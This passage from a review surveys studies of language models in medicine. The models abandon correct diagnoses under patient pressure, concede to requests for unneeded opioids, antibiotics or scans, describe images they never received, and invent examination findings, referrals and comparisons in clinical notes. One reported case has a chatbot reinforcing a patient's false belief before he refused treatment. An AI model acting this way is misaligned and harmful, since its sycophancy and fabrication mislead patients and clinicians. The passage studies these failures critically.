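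The study also gives a fairer test of medical training than the hallucination comparison described earlier, because MedGemma-27B and Gemma-3-27B share a base model. Under pressure towards a close but wrong diagnosis, MedGemma changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations and Gemma in 79.2%. Medical training seems to have helped here, although this is only one pair of models.

### Patients who demand unnecessary care

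A patient can also press for a treatment without disputing the diagnosis. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated emergency visits in which a patient asked for opioids for a recent back strain, antibiotics for viral sinusitis, or a CT scan for a low-risk headache. Guidelines advise against all three. The model playing the doctor had the relevant guideline in its instructions, and the model playing the patient was instructed never to accept a refusal. Each of the 19 doctor models had 75 conversations of ten exchanges each.

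Mistral Medium 3.1 agreed to the request every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 mini never did. Six models gave in in more than half of conversations, and seven in fewer than 10%. Newer models did not reliably give in less often. GPT-5 mini gave in 46.7% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the older GPT-4.1 nano. Two physicians reviewed 95 of the conversations and agreed almost completely with the panel of LLM judges about when a model playing the doctor had given in.

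The models agreed to 44.0% of the requests for CT scans, 37.9% of those for antibiotics and 27.2% of those for opioids. GPT-5 refused every request for opioids or antibiotics but ordered the scan in 52% of the headache cases, so its overall rate of 17.3% reflects a weakness specific to CT scans. Peng and colleagues did not test why the rates differ, but they plausibly suggest that addiction and overdose are more vivid in the training text than the harms of an unnecessary scan, such as radiation and incidental findings that lead to more tests.

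The patients used five tactics: fear, anecdotes, persistence, confident assertion and citing research. The tactics' average success rates ranged from 35.1% to 39.3%, with no significant differences. Peng and colleagues infer that a model vulnerable to one tactic is generally vulnerable to all. The averages don't establish this, because one model could be vulnerable to fear and another to citations, and each model was tested on each tactic only 15 times.

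They also argue that instructions are not enough to make a model safe. Many models did ignore the guideline they were given. But the study didn't test any model without the guideline, so the results can't show how much it helped.

Four of these models also took part in the study by Kim and colleagues, with very different results:

| Model | Changed its diagnosis after four objections | Agreed to unnecessary care |
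|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.8% | 36.0% |

The ranking almost reverses. This may be because the emergency doctor has to apply a rule from its instructions, whereas the diagnosing model has to defend its own judgment. Whatever the reason, a hospital can't assume that a model that scores well on one sycophancy test will resist a different kind of pressure.

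### The role, timing and evidence of a challenge

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık et al., 2026) varied four features of conversations in which a user made a false health claim. The user claimed to be a physician, nurse, medical student or layperson, and offered no evidence, one fabricated article or a fabricated expert consensus. The false claim came either in the opening question or after the model had answered correctly, and the model's instructions either did or did not contain the right answer. The study tested five open-weight models on all 48 combinations with 500 consumer health questions, ten times each, for a total of 1.2 million trials.

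The models tested by Ping and colleagues agreed with 6.99% of challenges that followed a correct answer and 2.53% of false claims in an opening question. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* also distinguishes between resisting a misleading opening and holding an answer under challenge. In the opening-question trials, Ping and colleagues counted any wrong answer that matched the false claim, including answers the model might have got wrong anyway, so the real gap would be larger than the measured one. However, they cite an earlier test on the same collection of questions that found more sycophancy when the false claim came first. The effect of timing may therefore depend on the models or the wording.

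Fabricated evidence had opposite effects in the two settings, as these rates of giving in show:

| False claim | No source | One fake article | Fake consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the opening question | 1.99% | 2.53% | 3.08% |
| After a correct answer | 8.69% | 6.63% | 5.67% |

Ping and colleagues examined the written reasoning of two models. When the fake evidence came after an answer, the models spent more of their reasoning on the user's claim and its source (24.1% of sentences, compared with 18.2%). A second turn may let the model examine the evidence separately instead of building it into an answer. The pattern was not universal, though. One fake article raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B abandoned correct answers from 7.91% to 12.55%.

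Models also tended to give in when they reconsidered their own earlier answer. When reconsidering took up more than 40% of the reasoning after a challenge, the models gave in about 77% of the time. Reconsidering may not be what causes them to give in, since the model may already be inclined to agree, and its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached the decision.

After an AI model answered correctly, the odds of it giving in to a self-described physician were 2.62 times those for a layperson, compared with 2.19 times for a medical student and 1.23 times for a nurse. Some deference to medical expertise would be reasonable, but it is hard to see why a student's view should carry more weight than a qualified nurse's.

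Supplying the right answer in the instructions cut the rate from 3.73% to 1.34% when the false claim came in the opening question, but only from 7.80% to 6.30% when the claim followed a correct answer. A system that retrieves the right guideline can therefore still agree with a user who disputes it.

How often models gave in depended more on the question than on the model. They gave in on 16.6% of trials about epidemiology and risk factors, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% for other topics. Many of these questions ask for figures, such as how many people have a disease. These resemble the arbitrary facts that models recall poorly, so a model may have little basis for keeping its own number over the user's. But weak recall can't fully explain the result, because the rate was still 13.7% when the instructions contained the answer.

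These rates are much lower than those of Kim and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Ping and colleagues used a single challenge and counted only shifts towards a specific false claim, while Kim and colleagues used up to four objections and counted any change of answer.

### Misleading opinions in dental and facial radiology

A false opinion can also reach the model as part of the case. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı, 2026) tested five models on 100 images and 100 written cases, asking for the most likely diagnosis. The models received each case three times, in separate sessions. The neutral version had no hint. The misleading version linked the finding to a plausible but wrong diagnosis without naming a source, and the authoritative version attributed the same diagnosis to a specialist radiologist.

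Accuracy across the five models ranged from 53.5% to 65.0% with no hint and from 28.5% to 44.0% with the specialist's supposed opinion. The odds of a sycophantic answer were almost three times as high with the specialist's opinion as with the anonymous hint. Images and text did not differ significantly overall, so access to the image did not protect the models. With the specialist's opinion in the prompt, the models' stated confidence was about the same for wrong answers as for right ones, so it gave no warning of errors.

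Whether the models were wrong to defer is less clear. Suppose a model gets 60% of cases right on its own and a radiologist gets 90% right. If nothing indicates which of them is mistaken, the model will be right more often if it always follows the radiologist. In this experiment the radiologist was always wrong, so the same policy did very badly. The drop in accuracy shows how much harm a mistaken colleague could do, but it does not show that deference is harmful on average. A test that mixed correct and incorrect specialist opinions could measure both the harm from mistaken opinions and the average effect of deference.

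Part of the change may also be random, because the researchers ran each version only once per model. They wrote all the prompts in Turkish, so the results may differ in other languages.

### Anxious patients with brain aneurysms

The effect of a patient's message is harder to judge when the decision is close even for doctors. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that may never burst, and treating it carries risks. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026) used 67 real cases of unruptured brain aneurysm from an Australian hospital service. A specialist team had recommended observation for 49 patients and treatment for 18.

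The researchers wrote four versions of each case with the same medical facts: a clinician's description, a neutral account by the patient, and two patient accounts that added a fear, one of treatment and the other of leaving the aneurysm alone. Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro answered each version five times, and the researchers used the majority answer.

Most recommendations did not move. In each comparison, between 78% and 97% of cases with a firm recommendation in both versions kept the same one. The changes that did occur differed by model:

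- Gemini withdrew its recommendation to treat in seven cases when the patient told the story, and added none. This removed its tendency to recommend treatment more often than the specialists did.
- ChatGPT kept that tendency in all four versions. But in seven cases it moved from clipping, which requires open surgery, to coiling, which works through a blood vessel. Gemini did the same in six.
- Claude stopped giving a clear recommendation in ten cases where it had favoured treatment, once the patient expressed fear of treatment.

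Not all of this is sycophancy. The neutral patient's account contains no belief or preference for the model to agree with, and it brought Gemini closer to the specialists. Claude's hedging does move towards what a frightened patient might want, but fear of an operation is a legitimate consideration in a finely balanced decision, and a doctor might also want to discuss it before recommending surgery.

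Narayan and colleagues conclude that anxiety moved the models away from the specialists' decisions more often than towards them (18 shifts to 10). This is weak evidence, because a split at least this uneven would happen by chance almost one time in five if each shift were equally likely to go either way. The specialists' decision is also a consensus rather than a proven best treatment.

They attribute the differences to the companies' training methods. They trace Claude's hedging to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to criticise its own replies using written principles, and the move to coiling partly to preference training. These explanations are conjecture, because the study compared three finished products that differ in many ways and did not vary the training of any of them.

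Tone may matter even when the recommendation stays the same. Gemini opened 85% of its replies with empathy when patients feared leaving the aneurysm untreated, and 40% when they feared treatment. Replies in the first group also used more confident wording than those in any other group the researchers analysed. A frightened patient could find such a reply very persuasive whether or not it matched the specialists' view.

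### Staged pressure and real consultations

Researchers or simulated users supplied the pressure in all these experiments. Even in the aneurysm study, which used real cases, researchers wrote the patients' fears.

These kinds of pressure have some basis in real use. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) cites analyses of real chatbot conversations in which patients often built their beliefs into their questions. *MedPRESS* (2026), a benchmark of five-turn conversations, bases its three types of scenario on reported patterns in health conversations. In the scenarios, users demand a medication or treatment, defend unsafe home care, or play down symptoms to avoid seeing a doctor.

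This makes the scenarios realistic, but their failure rates don't apply directly to ordinary consultations. The 23.2% from Manoranjan and colleagues applies to conversations in which the patient insists on a wrong diagnosis. If one real patient in twenty did so, a model with that rate would accept the wrong diagnosis in about 1.2% of all conversations. The true figure could be lower, because real patients may give up sooner than a program instructed to persist. It could also be higher, because Manoranjan and colleagues acknowledge that their cases contain more clinical detail than a layperson would normally provide, and a model given less detail has less evidence to support its diagnosis.

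Manoranjan and colleagues also recount a real case that The New York Times reported. In 2025, an elderly man with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia came to believe, wrongly, that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make him worse. His chatbot had convinced him and reinforced the belief, citing a study that it described inaccurately. His son got opinions from two of the doctors who wrote the study, and both contradicted the chatbot. The man still refused treatment, and by the time he relented it was too late to save him.

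## How models fill gaps in a patient's story

A model can invent a finding without any pressure from the user. An empty field in a form is often enough.

### From an empty field to a finding

Suppose that an ambient scribe has to write the note for the woman with the ramipril cough in a fixed template:

> History:
> Temperature:
> Chest examination:
> Plan:

The transcript has material for every heading except the third, because the doctor did not listen to her chest. The model can still invent a finding there. The heading implies that an examination took place, and the form has a space for the result. In the model's training notes, something nearly always follows that heading, so the model fills the space with the most likely text, which is a typical finding.

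"Not done" is an unlikely continuation because doctors who have nothing to record usually leave the heading out. In an invented set of 100 consultations for a cough, the doctor listens to the chest in 60 and records the result, which is normal in 48 cases and abnormal in 12. In the other 40, the doctor doesn't listen, and two notes say "Chest examination: not done" while 38 omit the heading. The heading therefore appears in 62 notes, and "not done" follows it in only two of them, or about 3%, although 40% of the patients had no examination. A template that prints the heading every time includes it even when the chest wasn't examined, a combination that is rare in the model's training text.

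The lack of any mention in the transcript should raise this 3%, but perhaps not by much. If half of the doctors who listen to a chest say nothing about it aloud, 30 of the 60 examinations will be missing from the transcripts. When the note has the heading but the transcript doesn't mention the chest, "not done" is then correct in 2 of 32 cases, or about 6%. A model that had learned these frequencies perfectly would still usually write "clear".

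Later training can change this habit. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026), a leading model wrote "Not documented" or a similar placeholder an average of 3.44 times per clinical note, while a small model trained on reference notes never did. The small model may have left fields out rather than invented findings. But it did copy the format of its training notes, using their one-letter section headings in all 250 notes even though the prompt asked for full words.

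Some forms have no way to record missing information. If the only options for alcohol use are "yes" and "no", a model has to choose one even when the record doesn't mention alcohol, and "no" looks harmless. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) gives a prompt for extracting data from discharge summaries. The prompt adds a third value, "not_documented", to 17 such fields and warns the model in capitals not to default to "no" when the note doesn't mention the subject. The warning suggests that this mistake was expected, but it doesn't show how often models make it.

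### Questions about images that nobody attached

One way to test for gap-filling is to ask a model about an image without attaching it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them with no picture attached to leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models received no other instructions. The categories ranged from chest X-rays and skin lesions to birds, number plates and paintings. One question was what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray".

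A reply passed if it reported no image or expressed uncertainty, and otherwise counted as a mirage. The models gave confident descriptions more than 60% of the time, averaged across the categories. Newer versions of a model sometimes did worse than older ones.

GPT-5 judged the replies and was instructed to check only whether each one mentioned a missing image or expressed any doubt. A reply that gave general information without describing a picture would also have counted as a mirage. This may inflate the rate somewhat, but the published replies clearly show models describing images they never received. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing histology slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with microscopic details that fit the tissue it named.

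Asadi and colleagues then added an instruction like those evaluators commonly use, telling the model to "base your statements on the visual evidence in the data". Most models now produced mirages 90–100% of the time. The instruction was meant to keep the model close to the evidence, but it had the opposite effect when there was no image, probably because it implied that one existed.

A false statement about attachments had a similar effect. The models detected a missing image more often in ordinary chat products than when software called them directly. But when the message began "Number of attachments: 1", the chat products produced mirages about as often as the models did when called directly. This matters for hospitals, where software may well report an attachment that failed to upload.

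The type of question also affects whether a model fills a gap or refuses to answer. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) records how often four open models refuse questions about a scene when the images are missing. Three never refused. Gemma-4-31B refused all 300 questions about whether views were consistent and 293 of 300 about spatial reasoning, but only 21 of 700 that asked it to count objects. A counting question clearly calls for a number, which may make the gap easier to fill. Whatever the reason, a model's refusal to answer one question is poor evidence that it will refuse the next one when information is missing.

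### Which diagnoses models invent

To see what models put in the gap, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and give a final diagnosis for five kinds of image: a mole, an electrocardiogram (ECG, a heart tracing), a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The invented diagnoses often included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs treatment within hours.

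Each request was for a diagnosis and included the false statement that it had one attachment. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what the model invents than of how often it would do so in practice, and it covers only one model.

What a model fills in may depend on the request, which would reconcile the preference for disease with the note template, where the typical filler is "clear". A routine note mostly records normal findings, whereas someone who asks for the diagnosis of a mole probably has a reason to worry about it. When asked whether a chest X-ray showed anything abnormal, GPT-5 invented a normal report that included clear lungs. An invented normal result is arguably more dangerous than an invented cancer because it may end the search, whereas an invented cancer will usually lead to another look at the image.

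Models may also differ in which interpretation they default to. In *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (2026), users described events between people in varying detail. When an account had little detail, models often settled on an interpretation it did not support. Some favoured the alarming interpretation, while others played events down when concern was justified.

### High scores without images

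Mirages can also make a model look better at reading images than it is. Asadi and colleagues measure this with a mirage score:

$$\text{mirage score}=\frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}\times 100\%$$

Across four models and six benchmarks, three of them medical, each model kept an average of about 70–80% of its accuracy without the images. Asadi and colleagues also report that, for every model on every benchmark, the text alone contributed more to accuracy than the images added.

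Some of their other figures don't fit this claim. They list how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images, which allows a separate calculation for two medical benchmarks, MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert medical questions):

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% |
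| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% |

On both benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro gained more from the images than from the text alone. The lists may come from different runs than the published scores, but they suggest the pattern is less uniform than Asadi and colleagues say.

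The mirage score also does not correct for chance. VQA-RAD, another of the medical benchmarks, consists of yes-or-no questions, so random guessing gets half of them right. If a model scores 70% with the images, guessing without them would give a mirage score of 71%. A high score shows that a benchmark is a weak test of vision, but only part of the score reflects the model's skill at exploiting the text.

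A small model that could not process images provides better evidence of how much the text reveals. Asadi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On test questions it had not seen, it beat every leading image-reading model in the comparison, and radiologists by more than 10% on average.

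The small model was trained on a huge number of questions from the same source, so it could learn patterns such as which answer tends to be right when a question has a certain wording. The radiologists had to read the X-rays, so the result doesn't mean that the model had learned more about chests than they had. It does show that questions can contain enough clues for a confident and usually correct answer without the image. A hospital therefore can't infer from such a benchmark that a model used the images.

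Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the models under comparison can answer without its image. This removed 77% of MicroVQA, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on the remaining questions fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% or so expected from random guessing among five options. The score is low partly because the cleaning discards questions where the text pointed to the right answer and keeps those where it pointed to a wrong one. The cleaned set therefore penalizes any model that uses the text, even properly. Asadi and colleagues accept that the new scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

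### What changed when the model was told to guess

GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks tested when it was told that the image was missing. In one condition, it received the usual prompt without the image. In the other, it was also told that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and a reason. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

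Asadi and colleagues infer that the model reasons cautiously from the wording when it guesses, but that in a mirage it behaves as if it had an image. They infer that behaving this way gives it access to patterns that deliberate guessing misses. However, the experiment changed several things at once. The added sentence disclosed that the image was missing and requested a guess and a reason, while the rest of the prompt still instructed the model to use the image. Contradictory instructions could lower accuracy on their own. A control that added an equally long instruction without mentioning the image would help separate these effects.

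Researchers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model to guess. Whatever the explanation, this method probably misses some of them.

### Whether a mirage is a hallucination

Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations. In their account, a model hallucinates when it adds unsupported details to a real task, such as a false citation in an essay. In a mirage, the model invents the basis of the task by treating a nonexistent image as something the user sent. They add that a mirage need not contain a false statement, since the answer may be correct.

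A mirage that describes findings is a hallucination under the definition used here, because it is presented as a report of an image and no image supports it. It is a hallucination even if the findings are correct, just as the scribe's "5 mg" was a hallucination even if the pharmacy's records confirmed it. A mirage is also the clearest case of narrative completion, because the tester removes something the answer needs and the model supplies it.

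The distinction still matters to reviewers. They can check for an ordinary hallucination by comparing the report with the scan, but to identify a mirage they first have to discover that the model never received a scan, and the report may contain no sign of this. If the right scan is in the patient's file, the report may even happen to match it.

The distinction between hallucinations and mirages is weaker as a claim about causes, since models fill gaps in much the same way when the image is real. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested ten models on images of familiar objects with one expected part removed, such as an aircraft without its horizontal stabiliser. The models tended to report the missing part as present. In one case, a model cropped the image correctly, which made the absence plain, but then concluded that the cropping had cut the stabiliser off. Under Asadi and colleagues' definition,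 these errors are hallucinations because the image exists, but they have the same form as mirages because the model replaces something absent with what is usually there.

### Claims about a person from three facts

Models behave the same way when given only text that says little about a person. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about an invented user, typically a job and a hobby or two, and set six tasks, including choosing a birthday gift, writing a letter of recommendation and describing the user's apartment. A separate model then sorted 143,616 claims about the users by whether they restated a given fact, extended it by one reasonable step, applied a stereotype or had no basis. Sun and colleagues call the last two over-inference.

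The share of claims that were over-inferences ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B, with an average of 41.6% across models. A human labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge 95% of the time about which were over-inferences, so judge error is probably not the main reason the rates are high.

Over-inference depended more on the task than on the model. The rate was 27.0% for the gift, which can draw on a stated hobby, and 57.8% for the apartment, about which the model had no information. It was 48.2% for the letter of recommendation, and most of those claims had no basis at all, not even a stereotype. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the genre, since such letters praise specific achievements and a model given only a user's job and cat has none to report. Readers of a referral letter or discharge summary similarly expect a past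 history and a social history, whether or not anyone asked about them.

The users had asked for these texts, and a helpful person might also have guessed at the apartment. The rates therefore measure how models respond when a task requires more detail than the evidence contains, and don't predict how often a scribe will invent a patient's history. The comparison would have been fairer if the models had been told that they could leave details out or ask for them.

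When Sun and colleagues instead asked the models to list what they could infer and link each inference to its evidence, the judge found only 0.7–4.6% of the items incorrect. Some of this gap arises because a model making a list can choose safe items, whereas one describing an apartment has to mention the furniture. But the models could also recognise many of their own inventions. For most models, the share of claims they flagged when auditing a text was a fairly good indicator of which of their texts contained more over-inference than usual. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that models contain more information about whether they can answer than is reflected in their replies.

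Comparing models by their own audits would be a mistake, though. Qwen3-8B flagged 13.0% of its claims, the lowest share of any model, while the judge flagged 48.7% of them. Kimi-K2.5 flagged 58.2% of its claims, while the judge flagged 43.1%.

### What causes the filling

These experiments show that models fill gaps, and that they do so more often when the prompt presupposes the missing information. They don't show why. Asadi and colleagues suspect that models learn to ignore images when the text already predicts the answer, but they call this explanation inferential.

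*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) argues that training rewards a model for predicting the answer from a question and its image, so a model that ignores the image loses only as much as the image adds to the question, which may be little. On the paper's benchmark, which covers ten kinds of image, at least one of five leading models answered 46.1% of the questions correctly without seeing the images.

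Training examples also nearly always include the right image, so training never determines what the model should do without one. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it then averages over the images that usually accompany such a question:

$$p(a\mid q,\varnothing)=\int p(a\mid q,v)\,\hat p(v\mid q)\,dv$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer, $v$ a possible image and $\varnothing$ the missing one. The term $\hat p(v\mid q)$ is the probability the model assigns to each image, given the question. If images that accompany questions about moles mostly show melanoma, the model will tend to diagnose melanoma. People collect and publish medical images because they show something abnormal, which would explain the preference for disease. Ahmed and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the share of diseased images in training.

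They did test the effect of complete examples, using the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When given questions with a black or wrong image, the model answered as if the image were right 44.7% of the time. After further training on questions with correct images only, this rate rose to 96.4%. When the training also included black and wrong images, with a refusal as the correct reply, the rate fell to 6.1%.

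This is the best evidence so far that training on complete examples can cause gap-filling, because the researchers changed only the training. But the gap-free data may not be the only cause. Instructing the original model to answer directly raised its rate from 44.7% to 89.9%, so much of the increase could come from learning to give short, direct answers. Forms with short fields require the same kind of answer. The human checks also suggest that the judge counted too many mirages, but probably not enough to explain differences this large.

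The internal process behind mirages remains uncertain. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest that the model forms something like a false image internally in some mirages and answers from the text alone in others. They base this on finding mirages easier to detect on some benchmarks than on others, and they leave the causal test to later work.

### Whether storytelling is part of the cause

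Models may also fill gaps because they have learned how stories go. Some researchers regard hallucination as a kind of storytelling that makes sense of incomplete information. If they are right, weakening a model's capacity for narrative should also make it hallucinate less.

In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) searched small models for internal features that were more active the more a text resembled a story, judged by its characters, sequence of events and setting. When they switched these features off, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote text that was much less like a story. With the features for characters off, Llama wrote general repair advice when asked for a story about repairing a bicycle.

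The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with switching off the same number of random features. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Test | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right ending for an English story | −9.1 ± 2.3 | −6.4 ± 1.9 |
| TruthfulQA (truth against common misconceptions) | +2.8 ± 2.2 | +2.5 ± 2.2 |
| FaithDial (replies faithful to supplied facts) | −2.0 ± 1.2 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
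| BEGIN (replies that the evidence supports) | +0.5 ± 1.6 | +0.5 ± 1.4 |

The features clearly help the models complete stories, but their role in hallucination is doubtful. Both models improved only slightly on TruthfulQA, and Liu and colleagues made 54 such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons. FaithDial and BEGIN are closer to clinical documentation because they test whether a reply agrees with its source. Neither model improved reliably on these benchmarks, and Gemma got worse on FaithDial.

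Liu and colleagues point out that the tests compare the probabilities of ready-made answers, so they don't show whether the models would hallucinate less in their own writing. None of the tests removed a necessary fact, either. Narrative features also may not be the cause of gap-filling. "Lungs clear" has no characters or events, and a model could fill that field from patterns learned from forms, without using narrative features. The "narrative" in narrative completion describes the result, a patient's story with no visible gaps, whatever the cause.

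### When invented details are useful

A model that plays a patient for trainee doctors needs to fill gaps, because no script can anticipate every question. In *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education*, Trewren, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draft scripts for five patients facing surgery, edited the drafts and gave them to GPT-4o. Four trainee anaesthetists then questioned GPT-4o as if it were the patient, or a colleague who had the examination and test results. The researchers had told the model to add details to the history if they did not affect the main problem.

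The model added details that were not in the script in 79 of 547 answers (14.4%). For example, it said that one patient had smoked for about 20 years and that another took 30 units of insulin glargine at night. Two reviewers judged every addition medically reasonable. In the only four errors, the model said that information was unavailable although the script contained it, including an ECG result and a patient's height and weight.

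The reviewers applied a lenient standard, and they had edited the scripts themselves. One patient denied having any dental crowns, but the examination section of the script listed one. The model did not have that section when it answered. The reviewers accepted the denial because real patients forget dental work. They also accepted a patient with a fracture who had received no pain relief, which they thought improbable but possible.

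Plausibility is a sensible standard for teaching because there is no real patient for the answer to misdescribe. The 79 additions would fail the removal test for narrative completion, as the researchers intended. In a real record, the same additions would be errors, however reasonable they looked. Trewren and colleagues warn that an invented insulin dose could lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong amount, and 30 units would go unnoticed because it is an ordinary dose.

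## Invented findings in records, reports and diagnoses

When a model fills gaps in a real patient's record, it often states a reasonable inference as fact. These statements are hard to spot because they fit the case, and people disagree about which of them are errors.

### Consent forms

*Quality, readability, and information fidelity of large language model–generated versus physician-authored informed-consent* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek-V4-pro's consent forms with physicians' forms for the same 70 patients. All had received targeted drugs, which act on specific molecules involved in a disease, from the rheumatology department of a Beijing hospital in 2025. The model worked from each patient's history, test results, diagnoses and treatment plan as of the day before the patient signed. The model and the physicians had to cover the same topics, including risks, benefits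 and alternatives.

Three rheumatologists scored the texts without knowing who had written them. The median score was 60 for the model and 50 for the physicians. Two other physicians traced every clinical statement back to the patient's data, and a third settled their disagreements.

| Forms with at least one | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 19 of 70 (27.1%) | 0 of 70 |
| Inaccuracy | 7 of 70 (10.0%) | 5 of 70 (7.1%) |
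| Omission | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 14 of 70 (20.0%) |

Only the difference in hallucinations was statistically significant. The model's hallucinations were mainly inferences about the patient that the data did not support.

Suppose a model is drafting a consent form for a woman with rheumatoid arthritis who is being offered a targeted drug. Such a form normally explains why the patient needs the drug. Her record lists methotrexate, an older treatment, but not how well it worked. Doctors usually turn to targeted drugs after older ones have failed, so the model writes "Your arthritis did not respond to methotrexate." That is probably true, but she may have stopped taking it because of nausea. In that case, another older drug might still be an alternative, and the form should tell her so.

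The rheumatologists who scored the forms had the patients' full data but barely noticed the problem. Both sets of forms got a median of 4 for fidelity to the record, and the average difference of 0.11 points was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Reviewers apparently miss much more when they judge a text as a whole, even with the record at hand, than when they check each line against it.

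The physicians had a perfect record, but their advantage over the model may be smaller than it looks because Xie and colleagues counted forms with errors, not errors per statement. The physicians' median score for describing alternatives was 1, compared with the model's 5, and a form that hardly discusses alternatives has less room for unsupported statements. On the other hand, the physicians wrote their forms after talking to the patients, so they could have included true details that were missing from the data. The reviewers would presumably have counted these as hallucinations, but they found none in the physicians' forms.

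### Examinations and referrals that never happened

A false examination finding is more serious than a doubtful inference, because the next doctor may decide not to repeat the examination. There is little direct evidence on how often AI scribes invent such findings.

*Same Illness, Different Voice* comes close to measuring this in an experiment where models rewrote patients' accounts. Besides inventing ages, the models added vital signs, laboratory values or drug doses that were not in the account. This happened in 29% of rewrites when the account focused on money and work, 19% when it focused on family and tradition, and 8% when it was already in a clinical style. A blood pressure reading implies that somebody measured it, so some of these additions are in effect invented examinations. The models also often added stock negatives such as "no known drug allergies". The overall rate of invention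 ranged from 5% of rewrites for Gemma-3-12B to 39% for Ministral-8B, so a hospital's choice of model could matter a great deal.

Studies of actual notes have found few clear cases. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* summarises a 2025 comparison by Song and colleagues, published in *JAMA Network Open*. One of the 50 notes written with help from a model based on Llama3-8B described procedures that had not occurred. One case in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well below 1% to about 10%.

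Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests of 20 AI scribes that the provincial government had approved for purchase. Each scribe processed two simulated consultations. According to Crooks and Liars' *Doctors Are Using AI Notes That Sometimes Make Sh\*t Up* (2026), nine scribes (45%) invented patient information, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details about mental health. The inventions included referrals for blood tests or therapy that nobody had made. These figures count scribes that erred at least once in two consultations, so the share of notes containing inventions could be lower than 45%.

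Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients* reports that the responsible minister objected that the errors occurred in testing, not in doctors' offices. But about 5,000 doctors in the province were already using AI scribes, and there is no obvious reason real consultations would be easier than staged ones. Doctors Manitoba, which represents physicians in a neighbouring province, describes errors in patients' records. A physician at the University Health Network found details that nobody had discussed during the visit, and one note reportedly included a symptom the patient had denied.

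Almost all the general practitioners interviewed for *Ambient scribe in general practice* also said that the scribe did not summarise the physical examination correctly, so they typed that section themselves. Their complaint could refer to invented findings or missing ones, and either could occur when a doctor examines a patient without describing the findings aloud.

Most evaluations can't separate these problems either. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated 356 AI-drafted notes for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias. An invented chest examination would count as a hallucination, as would an invented dose or diagnosis. To count invented examinations, researchers would need an observer or a video to establish what the doctor did.

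### Comparisons with scans the model never received

Radiologists usually compare a scan with earlier ones, so their reports contain phrases such as "unchanged since the previous study". Early report-writing models learned from single chest X-rays paired with reports like these. One image can't show what an earlier one looked like, but the models still learned to predict the comparisons. As a result, the models described changes since scans they had never received.

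This is narrative completion, but unlike in a mirage, the model has an image and may describe it accurately. A reviewer who checks the report against the current scan could confirm every other sentence and still miss the invented comparison.

The comparison with earlier scans can matter more than the finding itself. Doctors generally consider a small solid lung nodule benign if it has not grown for two years. If a model describes a nodule as "stable" without an earlier scan to compare, doctors could stop following up a growing cancer.

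Some newer systems accept earlier scans as well as the current one, so they have a legitimate basis for comparisons. A tester can still apply the removal test to them by withholding the earlier scan and checking whether the comparison disappears from the report.

### Early diagnosis and the 80% failure rate

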